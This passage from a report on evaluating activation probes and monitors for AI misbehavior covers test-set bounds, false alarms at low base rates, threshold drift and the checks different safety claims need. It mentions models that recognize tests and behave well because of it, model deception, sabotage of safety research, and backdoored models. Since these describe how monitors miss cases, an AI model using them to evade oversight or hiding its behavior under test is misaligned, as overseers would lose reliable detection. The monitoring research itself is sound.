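A probe still needs testing even if it was built from a careful example set, written by several people and including examples that separate the behavior from likely confounds. A small test supports only a weak claim. If the probe catches all five real incidents in its test set, it may be excellent, but it may also miss nearly half of such incidents and have caught these five by luck.

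### What a clean test record can rule out

Suppose a tool fails on a share p of cases and the test cases are independent. It then gets through n tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

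| Tests without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The same bound applies to recall, because a missed positive is a failure. Detecting five positives out of five supports a claim of only about 55% recall, and detecting three out of three supports 37%. To claim at least 90% recall, a developer needs 29 positives without a miss, or 46 with one miss.

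False positive rates are easier to estimate because harmless cases are plentiful. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe that monitors the activations of Beam, a large model from the company Reflection AI, for signs that someone is using it for cyberattacks. They compared the probe with three language models that read the text instead. At the strictest setting, none of the three flagged any of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.09% on each model's false positive rate, while Alfano and colleagues give 0.12%, using a slightly more cautious interval. They also warn against reading too much into the standard error of zero in their table. It comes from a *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the test cases at random, and since the original cases included no false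 positives, none of the redraws could include any either.

The bound is weaker when test cases are related. If 30 transcripts are variations on five scenarios, the effective sample size could be as low as five, which raises the highest failure rate compatible with the results from 9.5% to 45%. At a looser setting, the Beam probe wrongly flagged 19.3% (11 of 57) of the harmless sessions supplied by the company Gray Swan. Alfano and colleagues estimated the standard error by resampling whole groups of related sessions and got 8.6 percentage points. If the 57 sessions had been independent, it would have been 5.2 points, so they carried about as much information as 21 independent sessions.

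### Rare behaviors produce mostly false alarms

Even an accurately measured detector can be hard to use if the behavior is rare. Let π be the share of cases that are bad, R the recall and f the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)f)

Suppose one case in 10,000 is bad, and a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. A million cases include 100 bad ones, of which the detector catches 90, and 999,900 harmless ones, of which it flags 9,999. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, fewer than 1 in 100. Perfect recall would barely change this. To make half the alarms real, the developer has to cut the false positive rate to about 0.009%, and demonstrating a rate that low takes about 33,000 harmless test cases with no false alarms.

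This problem is usually hard to see on test sets because they contain so many positives. Of the 3,277 sessions in the Beam test set that came from deployment data, 1,459 were harmful. At the stricter of two settings, the probe caught 72.7% of the harmful sessions and flagged 1.3% of the harmless ones, so about 98% of its alarms were real. If only one session in 10,000 were harmful and these rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 180 would be real.

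That estimate may be too pessimistic, since ordinary traffic is probably easier to classify than the harmless sessions in this test set. The probe flagged only three of the 3,217 coding sessions at the same setting. With that false positive rate, about one alarm in 14 would be real, but the rate is uncertain because it is based on three false alarms.

### A stable AUROC can hide a broken threshold

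The impatience probe in the first section scored four impatient and ten patient answers, with an AUROC of 0.85. Suppose an update to the model raises every score by 20 points. The AUROC is still 0.85 because the order of the scores doesn't change, and recall at the old threshold is still 75%. But the probe now flags four of the ten patient answers instead of one.

Varshney constructed a larger example with 1,200 artificial cases. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction left the AUROC at 0.8037 but lowered accuracy at the original threshold from 0.735 to 0.550, not much better than guessing. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. When Varshney instead weakened the signal relative to the noise, the AUROC fell by up to 0.13, and a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37% of the lost accuracy.

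A developer therefore has to know whether the scores have shifted or the signal has weakened before choosing to adjust the threshold or retrain the probe. Varshney recommends running the same inputs through both versions of the model and fitting a line that predicts the new scores from the old ones. In the artificial example, the slope stayed at 1 after a shift and fell to 0.69 when the signal was cut to 60% of its strength. The example shows that AUROC can miss a shift, but it doesn't show how often real updates cause one.

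A threshold can also become misleading when the data changes, even if the model stays the same. Alfano and colleagues set their looser thresholds so that the probe would flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set (data reserved for choosing settings). They then applied the same thresholds to data from other sources.

| Test data | Harmful cases detected | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
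| Synthetic attack sessions | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Sessions from Gray Swan | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Conversations from Handshake, another supplier | 98.1% | 9.6% |
| Single requests from a public benchmark | 78.7% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary coding sessions | – | 0.6% |

The false positive rate varied more than thirtyfold. A developer who measures a 5% false positive rate on validation data and quotes it for other data may greatly overstate or understate the true rate.

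### Four claims and the checks they need

Developers use the same few examples to support different claims, from "this vector changes the model's answers" to "this model does not deceive". No agreed standard lists the checks each claim needs. The table is a proposal, reasoned from the bounds above and the failures described in earlier sections.

| Claim | Checks |
|---|---|
| A vector can shift the behavior | Random directions of equal length; new prompts for the chosen vector; a count of all vectors tried |
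| A detector works on data like its examples | Enough independent test positives; resampled example sets; several seeds; a count of all probes tried |
| The detector works in deployment | All checks for familiar data, plus independent authors, shifted test sets, fresh positives and false alarms on ordinary traffic |
| The behavior is absent | All checks for deployment, plus a lower bound on recall for the behavior as it would naturally occur, and tests that reach the situations where it would occur |

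### Steering claims

The claim that a vector can shift a behavior is modest, since one good vector proves it. But that vector has to shift the behavior more than random directions do, as in the risk-taking experiments. A vector no better than random has a 1 in k + 1 chance of beating k random directions, so a developer who judges by rank alone needs at least 19 random directions for a test at the usual 5% level.

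The number of vectors tried matters just as much. If a developer tests twelve useless vectors and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 46% chance that at least one passes. The simplest remedy is to test the chosen vector again on prompts that weren't used to choose it. Alternatively, the developer can compare the best of the twelve vectors with the best of twelve random directions, repeating the comparison many times with new random directions.

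Resampling the examples is optional here, because a vector that works is useful even if another sample would have given a different one. Resampling becomes necessary when the developer claims that the *recipe* works, since other people will then apply the recipe to their own examples. A developer who claims that two directions are the same should also report κ, or at least the number of examples and dimensions.

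If the claim depends on the behavior's name, such as "sycophancy", the vector should also work on examples by other authors.

### Detection on familiar data

A test set can show how well one probe works, but not how much its performance depended on which training examples were drawn. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes this variation in its confidence intervals by redrawing each dataset 2,000 times, refitting the monitors and recalibrating their thresholds each time. Alfano and colleagues redraw only the test sessions, and state that their intervals leave out the uncertainty from training and calibration. This omission probably matters little with a million training examples, but with five positive examples, the draw could easily be the largest source of error.

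Running several seeds takes less work than collecting new examples, but it measures less. Varshney used five seeds to split the same 520 harmful prompts in different ways, and notes that this measures variation between splits and isn't independent replication.

A developer also has to count the probes left out of the report. If the results of 2,500 equally good probes differed only by noise, the best would appear about 3.5 standard deviations better than the average. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes an automated search through about that many designs. The Google DeepMind researchers believe that a large early improvement came partly from noise, and the gains were smaller on test data than on validation data. They also trained each of their main probes with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss. This lowered the test loss by an average of 0.008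 across designs compared with the median seed, while choosing a better design lowered it from 0.064 to 0.025.

Separate validation and test sets solve most of this problem, as long as the developer doesn't keep returning to the test set. Alfano and colleagues searched 648 configurations on validation data and then reported results on other sessions. A paper that reports many comparisons on the same test data can instead widen its intervals. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) calculates intervals that hold for all 72 of its comparisons at once, resampling whole groups of related tasks. For 72 independent comparisons, such intervals would be about 1.7 times as wide as ordinary ones.

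Some figures rest on too few cases to be worth reporting. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of detectors for malicious instructions hidden in documents, reports an estimate of how severe a detector's misses are only when there are at least ten. The cutoff of ten is a judgment call, but setting a cutoff in advance helps keep a developer from reporting an impressive percentage based on three cases.

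### Detection in deployment

A probe can work well on familiar data and fail almost completely when one feature of the data changes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a simple linear probe trained on short prompts missed 14% of short attack requests, but 99% when the requests were embedded in very long prompts full of computer code. No test on short prompts would have revealed this failure. Some other designs did far better, also without training on long prompts.

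Shifted test sets cover only the changes that the developer has thought of. New positive examples, collected after the probe and its threshold are fixed, can reveal changes the developer missed. These examples should come from people who had no part in building the probe, because a developer who knows its weaknesses may choose examples that avoid or target them.

Reviewing only the cases the probe flagged gives a biased sample, because it leaves out every case the probe missed. Random checks of unflagged cases are fair but nearly useless when the behavior is rare. If one case in 10,000 is bad, a check of 3,000 unflagged cases would probably find nothing, even if the probe caught only 10% of bad cases. Developers therefore need incidents discovered in other ways, such as through user reports, or attacks that testers planted.

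Planted attacks have their own limits. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks by Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan developed. Without the probe, 8.27% of Shade's attempts succeeded, and with it, 0.56% succeeded without an alarm by the end of the model's response. The probe still missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviors that Shade tried to elicit. Shade had no feedback from the probe, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would work against an attacker trying to evade it.

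Label errors limit all of these measurements. A language model labeled the Beam data, and when the researchers read passages that the probe had flagged but the model had labeled harmless, many appeared to be harmful, so some of the measured false positives were probably correct. *Confidently Wrong* addresses the opposite problem, that a missed attack may be harmless in practice, by running attacks against working models to find out whether they succeed.

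The developer has to repeat the tests when the model changes. Finding no significant drop in recall isn't enough, because a small test can miss a large drop. Varshney recommends an *equivalence test*, in which the developer states the largest acceptable change in advance and then shows that the real change is smaller. To rule out a 5-point drop from a recall of 90%, a developer needs about 195 independent positives before the update and 195 after it, even if the measured recall doesn't change. Running the same positives through both versions can reduce this number.

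### Claims of absence

Suppose a probe monitors 10,000 sessions and reviewers find that none of its alarms is real. If the behavior occurs in a share p of sessions and the probe has recall R, the rule of three gives

p < 3 / (10,000 × R)

If the only evidence of recall is five detections out of five, R may be as low as 0.55, and the behavior may still occur in 0.055% of sessions, or about 550 per million. The calculation combines two bounds that each have 95% confidence, so its overall confidence is guaranteed to be only 90%.

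R has to apply to the behavior as it would naturally occur. If all the test positives came from models instructed to deceive, the developer doesn't know R for a model that deceives on its own. If R is zero for that kind of deception, a million quiet sessions are no evidence against it.

A model may also behave well because it recognizes a test. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic audited it with a tool that translates activations into text, and found cases in which the model had apparently concluded that it was being tested but didn't say so. Good behavior in such tests may not carry over to real use, however many the developer runs.

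Some researchers avoid the problem by arguing from a model's abilities instead. In a discussion of the forum post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one participant notes that AI control research usually assumes that methods for detecting deception don't work, and relies mostly on showing that "the AI can't do X". A developer who can show this doesn't need examples of the model trying. But the developer has to show it again for every more capable model, and at some point the claim stops being true.

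If neither argument is available, the developer can still make a narrower statement, such as that a probe which caught all five constructed cases found no real ones in 10,000 sessions of a certain kind. A reader can work out how much risk remains from this statement, but not from "we found no evidence of deception".

### What developers report

Production probes use far more data than a handful of examples, though not always for every kind of case. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* lists 3,175 training examples, only 41 of them multi-turn attacks. The selected probe missed 26% of these attacks and 9% of short ones. The shortage of examples may explain only part of this gap, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the same prompts without training for the task, also missed more of the longer attacks (14% versus 9%). The Beam probe had over a million labeled passages, and its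 performance was still improving at that size.

The Gemini paper reports uncertainty unevenly. Its main table omits error bars, but it tests the differences between probes separately. It says that many of its results have large error bars, which makes it hard to recommend a single design. It gives the sizes of most of its test sets, but not the number of harmless conversations about security. The false positive rates for the multi-turn ones are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that there were 61. The selected probe's rate of 11.5% would then be 7 of 61, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 22%.

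The same paper is unusually clear about the trade-off its threshold is meant to make, so readers who disagree can see exactly where. The researchers chose the threshold by weighting false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, and false alarms on harmless security questions less than half as heavily as missed attacks.

The AI companies' own documents describe procedures that match some of the proposed checks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the monitors. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Outside groups like these could supply positives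 from independent authors.

Anthropic presents the findings from its Opus 4.6 audit as case studies. The format is appropriate because a single well-documented case can show that something happens, but not how often.

Guidance on safety claims is at an earlier stage. Industries such as aviation rely on *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It offers initial guidelines but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses whether test results hold outside the test and whether models recognize that they are being tested. The UK AI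 Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) states that many monitoring techniques are new and that "their efficacy and limits are poorly understood".

Anthropic's interpretability team is similarly cautious about its own tools. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team has turned toward monitoring activations partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic already runs monitors based on this work in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

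### What a weak detector can justify

This standard may be hard to meet for rare harms. If one transcript in 10,000 shows the behavior, a team reading transcripts at random would need about 290,000 of them to find 29 positives. If the behavior is a model sabotaging its developers' safety research, the team can't responsibly wait for 29 cases before acting. That is a good reason to deploy a detector early, but it doesn't justify claiming a recall that the team hasn't measured.

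A handful of real incidents can often show that a probe is inadequate, even though it's too few to show that the probe is good. For example, if a probe misses two of five incidents, its recall is very unlikely to be as high as 95%, because a probe that good would miss two or more out of five only about 2% of the time.

The team can also supplement real cases with constructed ones if it allows for the difference between them. At the stricter setting, the Beam probe caught 92.1% of harmful sessions from the synthetic campaign but 72.7% of those from deployment. A team with only synthetic results should expect the detection rate to drop in deployment, but it cannot know in advance by how much.

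A weak detector can justify some responses to an alarm but not others. Acting on an alarm is worthwhile if the chance that it is real, multiplied by the harm prevented, outweighs the effort and harm of acting. In the example with 10,089 alarms, about one in 112 is real. Reading flagged transcripts is therefore worthwhile if catching one real case justifies the effort of reading about 112 of them. Banning every flagged user would punish about 111 innocent people for each guilty one.

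This is why developers often use probes as a first stage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that passes flagged conversations to a stronger classifier instead of refusing them, so the first stage can flag many more conversations without causing many refusals. Activation probes are "layer 0" of OpenAI's monitoring system, followed by a model that reviews the flagged activity, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and human responders.

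A second stage helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the probe. Suppose a reviewer model also has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, with errors independent of the probe's. Of the 10,089 alarms, it passes on 81 real ones and about 100 false ones, so 45% of the remaining alarms are real. If the two make similar mistakes and the reviewer wrongly confirms a fifth of the false alarms, only about 4% are real. The whole system's recall falls to 81% in both cases, and a second stage cannot recover cases the probe missed.

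A weak detector can add to existing safeguards much more easily than it can replace them. A team that adds a probe and keeps its other safeguards is no worse off when the probe misses a case. But if the team stops reading a random sample of transcripts because the probe flags nothing, it needs evidence that the probe works in deployment.

A weak detector can also help find the examples that a better one needs. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple logistic classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the most useful conversations for safety evaluations. With the numbers above, a team would have to read about 50,000 random transcripts to find five real cases, but only about 560 flagged ones. The cases found this way are useful for training, but they will resemble those the probe already recognizes, so testing any probe on them would exaggerate its recall.
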